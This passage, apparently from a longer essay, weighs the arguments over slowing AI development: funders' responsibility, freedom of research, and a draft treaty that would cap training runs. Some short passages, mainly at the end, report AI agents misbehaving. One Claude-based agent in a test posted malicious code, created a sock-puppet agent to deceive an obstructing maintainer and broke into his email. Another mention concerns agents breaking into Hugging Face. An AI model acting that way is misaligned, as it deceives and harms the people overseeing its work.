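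One of their examples comes from the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who estimate that the amount of useful mental work AI models can do is growing more than twentyfold a year. For business to go on as usual, they write, current trends would have to "effectively grind to a halt". That may be right as a forecast if nobody intervenes. But the trends include how much companies choose to spend on chips and training runs, and extrapolating from their past choices can't show that they are unable to choose differently.

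People who believe that AI will arrive soon regardless should be able to say what evidence would change their minds. Anthropic's six-week delay was too short to provide it, since rivals may have used the time to catch up. A better test would be for a leading developer to stop for a year while others were able to overtake it. If they held back or failed to overtake it, that would count against the belief, but if they reached the same point on schedule, that would be good evidence for it. No such test could refute the claim that somebody will build AI eventually, because that claim sets no deadline, and for the same reason it gives no guidance about the next ten years.

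The belief can also be partly self-fulfilling. Suppose there are five developers, and each would stop if it expected the other four to stop. If they all expect the others to continue, none of them stops. If they all expect the others to stop, they all do. Their expectations prove correct in both cases, even though the companies, technology and preferences are the same. Investors strengthen the effect by funding whatever they think is coming, which pays for the chips and staff that bring it closer.

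Something similar happened on a smaller scale in the 1980s. Japan's government launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build machines that could reason, and American computer companies feared that Japan would overtake them. Some of the companies formed a research consortium in Texas, and the US Defense Department began a large programme of its own. Fear of a Japanese breakthrough had led to American spending on AI, but the breakthrough never came, and the Japanese project ended after ten years without reaching many of its goals.

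A self-fulfilling belief may still be reasonable for the person who holds it. If a laboratory's four competitors are going to continue, its managers are right to expect them to. But the industry as a whole, or a government with power over all five companies, is mistaken if it treats its own choices as beyond its control. "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable," writes Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He thinks that the direction of new technologies depends on where the money is, and that regulators can change this.

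### Critics of the goal

Other critics focus more on why AGI became the goal than on whether it will arrive. In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues argued that the field's dominant vision, of autonomous systems that outperform people at more and more tasks, was unproductive and dangerous. They wanted systems that add to human creativity and cooperation. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues develop the criticism in more detail, identifying six "traps" that keep researchers from choosing good goals and arguing that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

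| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of Consensus | People share a word and wrongly assume that they share a goal | Companies and journalists write about AGI as if everyone agreed what it is |
| Supercharging Bad Science | Vague concepts and poor experiments make weak research weaker | Researchers credit a model with "imagination" without checking that it has anything like the human faculty |
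| Presuming Value-Neutrality | People present a political or ethical choice as a technical one | Theorists define "universal intelligence" without saying whose idea of a valuable ability they are using |
| Goal Lottery | Incentives, circumstances or luck lead people to adopt goals that lack merit | Researchers chase top scores on popular tests because the scores bring money and reputation |
| Generality Debt | People rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for | Papers praise "generality" and never define it |
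| Normalized Exclusion | Those who set the goals leave out affected communities and other disciplines | Few universities can afford the computing power that gives companies their say over the field's direction |

Of these, the Goal Lottery relates most directly to money. OpenAI's public definition of AGI already puts economic value first. According to reports from December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had also privately agreed that OpenAI would be considered to have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system could meet that standard without general intelligence, for example by being very good at selling advertisements.

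Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the field to drop AGI as a goal rather than look for a better definition, though they admit that thoughtful definitions exist and that a future one might avoid the traps they describe. One reason is that the term carries so much cultural weight that interested parties can project utopia or doom onto it when they ask for more power and resources. Hendrix (2025) interviewed three of the group for *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, and they differed in tone. Margaret Mitchell said that the term works as a narrative for pushing forward whatever technology people in power want, and Eryk Salvaggio called it almost a form of faith. Blili-Hamelin said he had been surprised by how many accounts of AGI he found incredibly thoughtful.

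Their criticism shows that companies can raise money for a goal that nobody has properly defined, and that they benefit from the vagueness. It is much less useful for judging how dangerous the work is, because engineers can build something harmful even while pursuing a meaningless goal. When agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody had settled whether they were generally intelligent.

### Critics of the expectations

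In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) criticise technological determinism, by which they mean the view that superintelligence will transform society by itself and overcome any obstacle. They attribute this view to many AI chief executives, who predict a century of progress within a few years, and to some of the industry's strongest critics, who therefore see slowing capabilities as the main way to keep society safe.

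Kapoor and his co-authors see AI as transformative, but think people and organisations will limit how fast it changes things. In their example from medicine, a determinist expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases rapidly, while a sceptic replies only that clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and his co-authors would also ask how to make trials faster without making them unsafe. They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself, as they think it has for opponents of self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

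Their argument is strong against the promise of instant cures and the fear that most jobs will vanish within months of a new model's release. It is weaker against the fear of losing control. Hospitals and law firms adopt new tools slowly, but an agent that escapes from a test can act without being adopted. The usual delays also give little protection against AI that speeds up AI research, because AI companies use their own tools at once. Kapoor and colleagues answer that worry differently. They see a growing gap between tasks where a computer can check success and open-ended ones, and in their first tests expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier agents had written. They rightly plan to repeat the tests, because the result could change with any new model.

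People have long been suspicious of developers' predictions, usually about when a project will succeed. A founder who says that his project will succeed soon tends to raise more money than one who says it may take fifty years. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted that scientists could simulate a human brain within ten years. The European Union later made his Human Brain Project one of its largest research programmes, but nobody had simulated a human brain by the end of 2019. This can happen even when everyone is honest. If funders choose the most optimistic of a hundred scientists' honest forecasts, the scientists with the biggest budgets will on average be too optimistic.

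By 2019 some people were making the same charge about AGI, pointing to the money that predictions of its early arrival attracted and to AI researchers' hostility to critics since the 1960s. But researchers also had professional reasons to sound cautious, since they remembered funding collapsing after earlier exaggerated promises. In 2018 Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, both said that general AI was nowhere close. AI has since advanced much faster than most of the sceptics expected, though they may still have been right about the incentives.

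Exaggerated forecasts would not settle the argument about a pause. In *Enough about AI timelines* (2025), Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that a good proposal should hold up under most changes in the forecasts, and that hers does. She is right that moving the expected date from three years away to eight makes little difference to someone who thinks nobody knows how to build advanced AI safely, though moving it to the next century would.

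### What a debunking argument can show

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief is unreliable because of what caused it. The critic must show first that a certain cause, such as a financial interest, produced the belief, and second that it would have done so whether or not the belief was true. If both steps succeed and the believer has no other grounds, the fact that he holds the belief is not evidence that it is true.

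Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that AI will be able to replace most researchers within two years. A chief executive who is about to sell shares then announces that it will. You think executives in her position would say so 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. Her announcement is therefore one and a half times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and your estimate should rise to about 27%. If she would say it 90% of the time either way, your estimate should stay at 20%.

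However, it should not fall below 20%. Rejecting a claim because it came from someone with a stake in it is an example of the genetic fallacy, which means judging whether a belief is true solely by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are a very unreliable source of ideas about chemistry, but he and others could then test this one, and it was correct.

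The name of the field is another example. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, recounts that John McCarthy coined the term in a grant proposal. He and his co-authors needed a label that would tie together the problems they hoped to work on, appeal to their funder and set them apart from the rival field of cybernetics. She says it was a marketing term from the start. This origin does not show that AI research is empty seventy years later. Bender also argues, independently of the history, that people still use the term for unrelated technologies, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins and those that match photographs of faces.

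Debunking arguments are strongest when outsiders can't check the evidence. If a laboratory's managers say that AGI is close but that their reasons are secret, we can only ask how trustworthy they are. They may be telling the truth and have good grounds for secrecy, as physicists did when they kept quiet about nuclear fission. The managers could still publish a forecast and state how much of it depends on reasons they won't share. When somebody publishes an argument or a test result, by contrast, other people can examine it, and the author's shareholdings mainly affect how carefully they should do so.

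### Interests on every side

Karpf applies this to Amodei's call for a slowdown more carefully than most. He grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says. But when Amodei published his essay in September 2026, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors, had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public, boasting of a $30 trillion market. Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, because they would require the whole industry to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. He also argues that Amodei can revise the proposals whenever they hinder the company.

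As a debunking argument, this is inconclusive, because Amodei has interests on both sides. A leading developer gains if new rules lock in its lead, but it loses sales with every model it holds back. If he had called for faster development, critics could, and probably would, have attributed that to his commercial interests too.

Karpf's practical objection is better. Amodei wants outside evaluators, from groups such as the testing nonprofit METR, to work inside the companies and check that they keep their promises. Karpf asks who would pay them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator with the same skills and a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job at the company she is monitoring. If the company's backers match the salary, she will depend on them. He compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron until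 the energy company collapsed in fraud. He thinks supervisors inside banks do better only because governments require them and can impose heavy fines.

These points hold whatever Amodei's motives are. In his second essay, on 30 November, he wrote that only law could ensure that every company complied, which partly answers Karpf's point about force. Legislators could address Karpf's remaining question, about who pays the evaluators, by paying them from public funds.

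David Sacks, a venture capitalist who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, criticizes Amodei's plan from the other side. He calls it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the rules written to suit itself. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that compliance costs are fixed, so big laboratories can absorb them but the many businesses that make small custom models can't. If an audit cost $5 million, it would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company with sales of $10 billion, but all the revenue of one with sales of $5 million.

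In September, Trump's former AI czar told Anthropic and OpenAI that if they did not want to build superintelligence they could agree not to, and should stop asking for relief from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he would rather rely on product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause. People outside his party are also suspicious of the companies. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

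The debunking argument is no better as a refutation when applied to Sacks, even though investors in start-ups lose money when compliance becomes expensive. Economists can test his claim about fixed costs, and a legislator who found it correct could exempt small models from the rules. Some safety advocates would resist a blanket exemption, because people can download small models and remove their safeguards. That dispute is about which models are dangerous, and people can have it without knowing what Sacks or Amodei privately wants.

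Safety advocates face a similar charge, that they profit from alarm. Universities and think tanks sell expertise, which is more valuable when a technology is very dangerous. Sacks told reporters that the fears were "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Müller and Spielkamp add that talk of extinction suits the companies, because their profits are safe if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't. A company can therefore appear responsible by worrying about the far future while it avoids paying for harm it does today. They note that the charitable funder Open Philanthropy has put $336 million into AI safety research, and that its fellowship placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI policy.

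These facts establish influence and a possible source of bias. A small institute that depends on a single funder may find it very hard to announce that the danger has passed. But people who want to get rich can earn more elsewhere than at a safety nonprofit, as Anthropic's salaries show. The companies also now ask for laws that would limit them, which is evidence against the idea that warnings about the future are a way to escape regulation, though it is consistent with the companies wanting to choose the regulation. AlgorithmWatch competes for grants and attention too, and disqualifying every speaker who has an interest would exclude almost everyone from the discussion.

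### Paying for a laboratory

The people who fund a laboratory may also share responsibility for what it does. How much they share depends on whether their money let it do more than it otherwise would have, whether they could foresee how it would use the money, and whether they had any say in that use. A donor who pays only for safety tests has a better defence than one who gives general support, but not a complete one, because a laboratory that would have run the tests anyway can spend the savings on a larger training run.

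In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit whose backers had pledged $1 billion, so it could probably have survived without the grant. Open Philanthropy said it expected the main benefit to come from a partnership in which it would help shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. Its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that he was engaged to the sister of Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI at the time.

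Critics objected that a funder known for worrying about catastrophe was giving money and respectability to OpenAI, which would speed up the AI race. Defenders usually reply that OpenAI was going ahead anyway, and that it was better to have a worried person on the board than another enthusiast. If this is right, $30 million was a small price for a voice in what became one of the most important companies in the world. But this defence makes the funder more responsible than a passive donor in one respect, because a funder who pays for a say in a company's decisions has to answer for how it used that say.

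The best-known test of such influence went badly. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. In November 2023 the directors, who by then included Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and Toner left the board. The episode shows that directors with full legal power to remove a chief executive could not make the dismissal last once staff and investors with a great deal to lose opposed them. It doesn't prove that the board would have failed to stop a dangerous model, because the quarrel was not openly about one.

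Anthropic's early investors could hope for more, because its founders already shared their worries. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long warned about extinction from AI, led its first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, also took part. In 2023 Anthropic gave a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company the power to choose some of its directors. The trust, the six-week delay and the promise to admit outside evaluators make Anthropic the best case for the view that safety-minded investors can produce a more careful developer.

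The investors' contribution is harder to assess. If the founders would have done all this anyway, the money made an already careful company bigger but no more careful. It paid for more safety research and more capability research, and it gave OpenAI a stronger competitor. Whether that was good on balance depends on how much the rest of the industry copied Anthropic's precautions and how much it sped up to stay ahead.

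Investors can also lose whatever influence they have. Sam Bankman-Fried, who said he wanted to use his fortune to prevent disasters, invested about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022 through his cryptocurrency business, FTX. FTX collapsed that November amid a fraud for which he later went to prison. In 2024 its administrators sold the stake to repay creditors. They had a duty to get a good price but no duty to find a buyer who cared about human extinction, and the largest buyer was a company owned by Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund.

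On 19 November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, 980 million at $83 each (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). That is about $81 billion for roughly a twentieth of the company, and some 240 times what Müller and Spielkamp say Open Philanthropy has spent on AI safety research. A person who invested $10,000 supplied about one part in eight million of the total. She has next to no influence over what Anthropic trains, so she can't defend her purchase the way Open Philanthropy defended its grant. But because her contribution is so small, she also bears little responsibility for any particular model. A pension fund that bought a billion dollars' worth of shares has less excuse for not asking how Anthropic will use the money.

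The sale has also changed the position of the early investors. Anyone who bought shares in 2021 out of concern for safety and kept them now owns a fortune that grows with Anthropic's sales. They may be as worried as ever, but they should disclose their stake before they next advise a government on whether the company should slow down.

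## Freedom of research and its limits

A researcher who owns no shares in any AI company and recognizes the danger could still defend capability research as a way of finding things out. On this view, people have a right to seek knowledge, and others may object only to how they use it.

Almost nobody defends freedom of research without exceptions. In "Unacceptable Images", the opening chapter of *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher describes the "scientific faithful", who think that moral and political judgements should not affect which questions scientists ask or which answers they accept. But even they condemn the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left black men with syphilis untreated for the sake of research. They might also give up a line of research if its only possible application were catastrophic. Kitcher's example is a recipe for turning broccoli,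 bananas and bluefish into an explosive far more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. So research can be wrong because of its methods or its consequences. People disagree about how often this happens and who may intervene.

### Why people defend free inquiry

Some defenders of free research treat inquiry as a liberty. In *On Liberty* (1859) John Stuart Mill gave four reasons for letting people express unpopular opinions. The opinion may be true, or it may be false but still contain some truth. People who never hear their beliefs challenged come to hold them as prejudices, and eventually forget what the beliefs mean. Many scientists take these as reasons to leave research alone too, but Kitcher thinks Mill was mainly protecting people's freedom to work out how to live. A ban on a faster way of training neural networks would leave most people free to do that.

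Losing the freedom to do AI research could matter a great deal to researchers. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, describes science as a core part of his identity. When he began to doubt that he should work on AI, he considered changing careers and even taking his book about neural networks offline. Giving up such work is a real loss, though people in other dangerous trades also accept limits on work they love.

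Research also has benefits that nobody predicted. Breeding experiments on fruit flies led to medical genetics, and abstract work on computation led to word processors and the internet. A committee that funded only projects that looked useful might have rejected both. But harm is just as hard to predict. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, recalls that many physicists entered their field for the joy of discovery and then found themselves complicit in perhaps 200,000 deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He thinks the same naivety would be inexcusable today, though it was perhaps excusable then.

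The unpredictability of research is a reason to leave it free only if the good surprises outweigh the bad ones and people survive to benefit from them. It is also a weak defence of work with a declared goal, since developers who say they are trying to build superintelligence can't claim that nobody could have foreseen it.

A better argument, because it applies even when the knowledge is harmful, is that letting authorities choose what people may know is dangerous. Officials can be mistaken, as the Church was about Galileo, and they can use secrecy for their own ends. Bostrom quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that access to secrets gives insiders status and power, and so a motive to see publication as a threat. Bostrom also describes a "norm hazard", the risk that each convenient exception will weaken the habit of seeking and reporting the truth. These are strong reasons to distrust an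 official who can close a subject to research at will, but weaker reasons to oppose a narrow rule that the public can read, criticise and repeal.

### When knowledge does harm

Kitcher uses Mill's concern for freedom to argue for limits on research. He imagines a society in which many people once believed that a disadvantaged group was naturally unsuited to certain kinds of work, and some still privately believe it. If scientists investigate and their results seem to support the belief, the group will lose respect and public help, but if the results contradict it, little will change. The question is also so difficult that a careful reader of the evidence would put the probability that the belief is true at about 50%, while prejudice leads most people to treat it as nearly certain. In this case, the research will probably harm the group, has no real chance of helping it, and is unlikely to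 produce knowledge. Kitcher concludes that scientists ought not to do it, and he suspects that some research on race and sex differences fits this description.

Jaana Eigi disagrees in *Two Millian Arguments*. She draws on the philosopher Helen Longino, who argued that open criticism among researchers can overcome bias, including bias in the assumptions behind a hypothesis. If so, the remedy for bad research is more criticism. Kitcher accepts that debate often works this way, but not that it always does, and people harmed by a mistaken theory may wait a long time for it to be corrected.

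Kitcher opposes a ban even on research that he thinks scientists should not do, because a ban would persuade many people that the government was hiding an unwelcome truth and would let the researchers pose as Galileo's heirs. To justify a ban, its supporters have to show both that the research is wrong and that banning it would do more good than harm.

His argument applies only partly to AI. The harm he describes comes from people believing something on too little evidence, whereas a dangerous AI agent can do harm whatever anyone believes about it. Critics can correct a mistaken belief by refuting the paper behind it, but refutation won't stop an agent that has broken into a company's servers. His objection to bans is also weaker here, because a government that limits training runs is not obviously hiding a fact, though people may suspect it of wanting the technology for itself.

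Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information can be detailed data, such as the genome of a lethal virus, or just a general idea, such as the idea that fission could power a bomb, if a competent physicist hears it. Even pointing out which published facts are most dangerous can save an enemy a long search.

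Anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, can run the model. Knowing that a method works can be almost as useful to a rival as having the weights. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that a model could solve much harder problems if it reasoned at length before answering, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model about four months later.

Bostrom does not conclude that governments should censor such information. He thinks the best response is often to do nothing, and that clumsy suppression backfires. For example, *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a British intelligence officer, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. A milder response than censorship is for funders to invest less in certain research, without forbidding anyone to do it.

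Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. He gives the example of a recipe for making a large black hole on Earth. No defence would work against it, so the only protection would be to suppress the branches of science that led to it. He finds this example implausible but takes self-replicating machines more seriously, and he expects superintelligence to speed up the discovery of such recipes.

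It is very hard to prove that a field of research leads to a dangerous recipe, because the most convincing proof would be to describe the recipe, which would be unwise. The public may therefore have to judge a restriction without seeing the best evidence for it, which would leave Kantrowitz's insiders with the most power and the least supervision.

### Weizenbaum and Joy

People proposed limits on computer research long before large language models existed. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. He was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy, and he responded with *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) describes the book's subject as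 the immorality of using computers for tasks that only humans ought to do.

Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, which a program can do by calculation, from choosing, which requires judgement. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises his position as being that AI might be possible, but computers should never make important decisions because they will always lack compassion and wisdom. This is an objection to certain uses of AI. If a judge let a program choose prison sentences, Weizenbaum would condemn the judge however accurate the program was. Someone could accept his argument and still train the program, as long as no court used it.

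But *A Computer and Its Man*, another review of the book, from RAND, notes that Weizenbaum also thought some research should not be done at all. He objected to automatic speech recognition, for example, because he could see no pressing human problem that it would solve and feared that it would make eavesdropping much easier. It has made eavesdropping easier, but people who cannot type or see a screen now rely on it every day, a benefit Weizenbaum did not foresee. Defenders of free inquiry warn about this kind of mistake.

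In a 2000 essay for Wired, Bill Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. A nuclear weapon requires uranium or plutonium, but he thought these new fields might let small groups cause mass destruction through knowledge alone. He also thought any shield against these technologies would be about as dangerous as the technologies themselves. The only realistic alternative he saw was relinquishment, which meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He pointed to the American decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent. He admitted that people would lose some privacy and freedom to compliance checks, and that scientists would have to report one another.

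Max More replied to Joy within weeks, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), that relinquishment was unrealistic. Joy's proposal was also too vague to assess, because he did not specify which genetics research he wanted scientists to give up. A ban broad enough to prevent every engineered plague could also have prevented the mRNA covid vaccines. The mathematician John von Neumann had recognized this difficulty in 1955. In a passage that Nielsen quotes, he wrote that it is never possible to "separate the lions from the lambs". If he was right, anyone who wants to stop a line of research has to define it and weigh the useful work that would stop with it.

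### Learning, publishing, building and using

Joy wanted to stop the search for certain kinds of knowledge, the hazards Bostrom describes arise when information spreads, and Weizenbaum objected mostly to what people do with machines. Freedom of inquiry does not equally cover seeking knowledge, spreading it and applying it.

| Act | In nuclear physics | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Learning a fact | Finding that neutrons can split uranium atoms | Finding that a new training method works |
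| Publishing it | Printing the result in a journal | Posting the method online |
| Building a dangerous object | Assembling a bomb | Training a model that can break into other people's computers |
| Using it | Dropping the bomb | Giving the model a target |

Learning a fact harms others only if someone acts on it. Publishing the fact lets strangers act on it, and publication can't be undone. A dangerous object can also be stolen or go off by accident, even if its owner never means to use it.

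Training a frontier model is mainly a way of building a working system that others can copy and run. It is also partly a way of learning, because developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do. Training and testing involve some use too, since developers have models attempt tasks with real tools long before release. Bostrom makes a related distinction when he leaves most dangers from advanced AI out of his category of information system hazards, because they come from the system's own agency.

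A running model can send messages, spend money and attack computers, which a printed list of its weights can't do. This weakens the possible objection that a model is only a long list of numbers, so that training it is calculation and releasing it is publication. Programmers made a similar argument when the US government classed encryption software as a munition, protesting that code is a form of speech. But a virus's genome is also a string of symbols, and few people think this gives anyone a right to make the virus.

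Even people strongly committed to science accept rules about how scientists may experiment. Freedom of inquiry therefore protects a large training run about as much as it protects experiments with dangerous materials. Theory and discussion have a much stronger claim to this protection, and a rule that restricts them needs a separate justification.

### A treaty that would restrict research

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The rules for each AI training run would depend on how many arithmetic operations it takes. Runs below 10²² operations would need no permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴,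 American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each run, which could use only methods on an official list. Runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal, apart from authorised exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. This limit would have prohibited the training of DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research because capability comes from better algorithms as well as more computing power. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate it falls a hundredfold in a little over four years, so a training run small enough to need no permission could then match one at today's legal limit. Regulators could keep lowering the limits, but eventually they would have to monitor home computers.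 Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by as much as about two years of ordinary progress. A very different approach to AI might need very few chips.

This argument is sound if the aim is to hold capability down for decades, but it does not justify a research ban during a short pause. At the estimated rate, algorithms would improve about ninefold over two years, and regulators could offset that by lowering the ceiling from 10²⁴ operations to about 10²³. There would still be a risk of a sudden jump, but a government might reasonably prefer that risk to policing what researchers study.

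The draft would restrict four kinds of research:

- ways to make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- ways to spread training across many sites or otherwise evade the limits;
- better manufacturing of AI chips;
- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international body would classify each restricted activity as either controlled, so researchers could continue it under monitoring, or prohibited. Governments would have to prevent prohibited research and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. National agencies would punish violations and provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and monitor where they work. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

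Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They present the ban without enthusiasm, as a necessary condition for preventing superintelligence. They hope the harm outside AI will be negligible, even if the restrictions have to be somewhat broad within it. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. However, about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and many of them work on topics close to the restricted ones.

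They also accept that a government could abuse the power to track researchers. They reply that superintelligence would be worse for freedom, because a company that built one and could control it might give between one and ten people unrivalled power. That is a fair reply to someone who prefers no treaty at all, but it doesn't answer someone who would limit large training runs and leave research alone.

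The draft also gives officials considerable discretion. The head of the technical body could change the boundaries of restricted research immediately, for thirty days, if waiting would pose a security risk. After that, the change would need the approval of an executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Either country could veto a new restriction, which is a useful safeguard, but either could also veto the removal of an old one, even if researchers thought it had been imposed by mistake.

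Enforcement would be intrusive and technically difficult. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), three of the drafters, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, judge that governments could already track key researchers, but that defining which algorithmic research to ban, or monitoring researchers' computers, would take significant further work. They acknowledge that such measures would significantly expand governmental authority over AI.

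The draft is also mostly about human researchers. When it was written, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to advance AI research much by themselves. Less than a year later, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. A ban on research by people would leave a large gap if they could still use existing models to search for better algorithms. Barnett and his co-authors suggest that developers could instruct models to refuse such work, but people can remove that instruction from a model they have downloaded.

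### Three cases

A mathematician studying why neural networks learn may not know until she has finished whether the draft restricts her work, even if she uses only pen and paper. The draft permits her to prove a theorem that explains existing models without helping anyone build better ones, but it restricts research that proves a general system needs far less computation than people thought.

Every defence of free inquiry applies to a theorist studying AI. Her thinking harms nobody, its benefits are unpredictable, and the authorities could enforce a ban only by questioning her about her ideas. Yet Scher and colleagues can't easily exempt her, because a few people with ordinary equipment might develop a new approach to AI that their limits on chips wouldn't cover. Requiring her to show certain results to independent reviewers before publishing them would reduce that risk and leave her free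 to think. She also has a duty to consider the harmful uses of her work. Kitcher argues that researchers who claim to be moved only by curiosity deceive themselves if those uses ought to be obvious to them.

A university group that finds a way to train models with a tenth of the usual computation is harder to judge. Its experiments are too small to need permission under the limits on training, but the limits on research would cover them. At the estimated rate of progress, an improvement of this size would normally take about two years. If the group publishes, everyone training a model just below the legal ceiling, or training one in secret, will get ten times as much from the same computation.

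The group's method would also help hospitals and poorer universities, but the exemption for specific applications might not cover it, because it works for models of every kind. The draft treaty would probably have classed the transformer as restricted research too. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017 mainly as a better way to translate between languages, and biologists have since used versions of it to predict the shapes of proteins. The hope that the treaty would do negligible damage outside AI therefore looks optimistic.

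Whether anyone should stop the group from publishing depends on what other rules exist. If companies may train models of any size, secrecy at one university will achieve little, since companies look for similar savings themselves and often keep them private. If large runs are illegal, publication could undo the limit for everyone, so there is a reasonable case for delaying or restricting publication. The group should then be able to continue its work under monitoring, as the draft's "controlled" category would allow, and to appeal to someone other than the officials who imposed the restriction.

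Suppose a company plans a run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the draft's ceiling. The company will learn something from the run, but a chemist also learns something by making nerve gas. It will also own a powerful system, which it will start to use before outsiders know what the system can do. If it keeps its methods secret, as most frontier developers do, it can't appeal to Mill's case for open discussion either. A ban on the run would leave its staff free to study existing models and argue in public that the treaty is a mistake.

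The company therefore has to defend the training run as it would defend a chemical plant, by showing that the risk to everyone nearby is acceptable, though none of this proves that the run is too dangerous. A university that rented enough chips for the same run would have to meet the same standard.

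## Imposing risk on people who have not agreed to it

One way to judge whether a risk is acceptable is to imagine asking the people who would bear it. Häggström imagines that you are in the back of a taxi with your two closest relatives when the drawbridge ahead begins to lift. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. You would save five minutes, but you work out that there is a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so you tell him not to.

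Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, who in August 2025 was deciding whether OpenAI should release GPT-5. You knew the odds in the taxi, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a new model will escape human control. GPT-5 could do far more good than a quicker taxi ride, but it might endanger eight billion people instead of four. Altman also asked almost nobody, whereas the driver asked his passengers. Häggström thinks each of these differences gives Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

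He is surely right about the need to ask, but the size of the benefit counts in Altman's favour. If the passengers can expect to live another forty years, a 1% chance of death shortens each one's life by about five months on average, some 40,000 times what they gain. A developer who hopes to cure diseases is offering far more in return for the risk. The taxi example shows that nobody may risk other people's lives for almost no benefit, but we still have to work out how much risk a large benefit would justify.

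### The argument step by step

With the steps he leaves implicit filled in, Häggström's case against the companies runs as follows:

1. Building ever more capable AI with current methods exposes everyone alive to a substantial chance of death.
2. Almost none of these people have agreed to this, and they can't escape the danger by refusing to use AI.
3. Exposing people to a substantial chance of death without their agreement wrongs them, unless there is a justification that holds for each of them.
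4. Developers have no such justification at present.
5. So developers wrong everyone by continuing, even if nobody ever comes to harm.

Whether the research puts everyone in danger is a question of fact. Häggström argues that people can build machines far better than humans at whatever it takes to gain power, and may do so soon. Unless developers learn to align such machines, the machines' goals may be very different from ours. A test that the UK's AI Security Institute ran this year provides some evidence for the last point (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). An agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent created a second agent to pose as an ordinary user and argue that the code was reasonable. It also broke into the maintainer's email. So agents sometimes deceive people who obstruct them, though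 that is far short of overpowering everybody.

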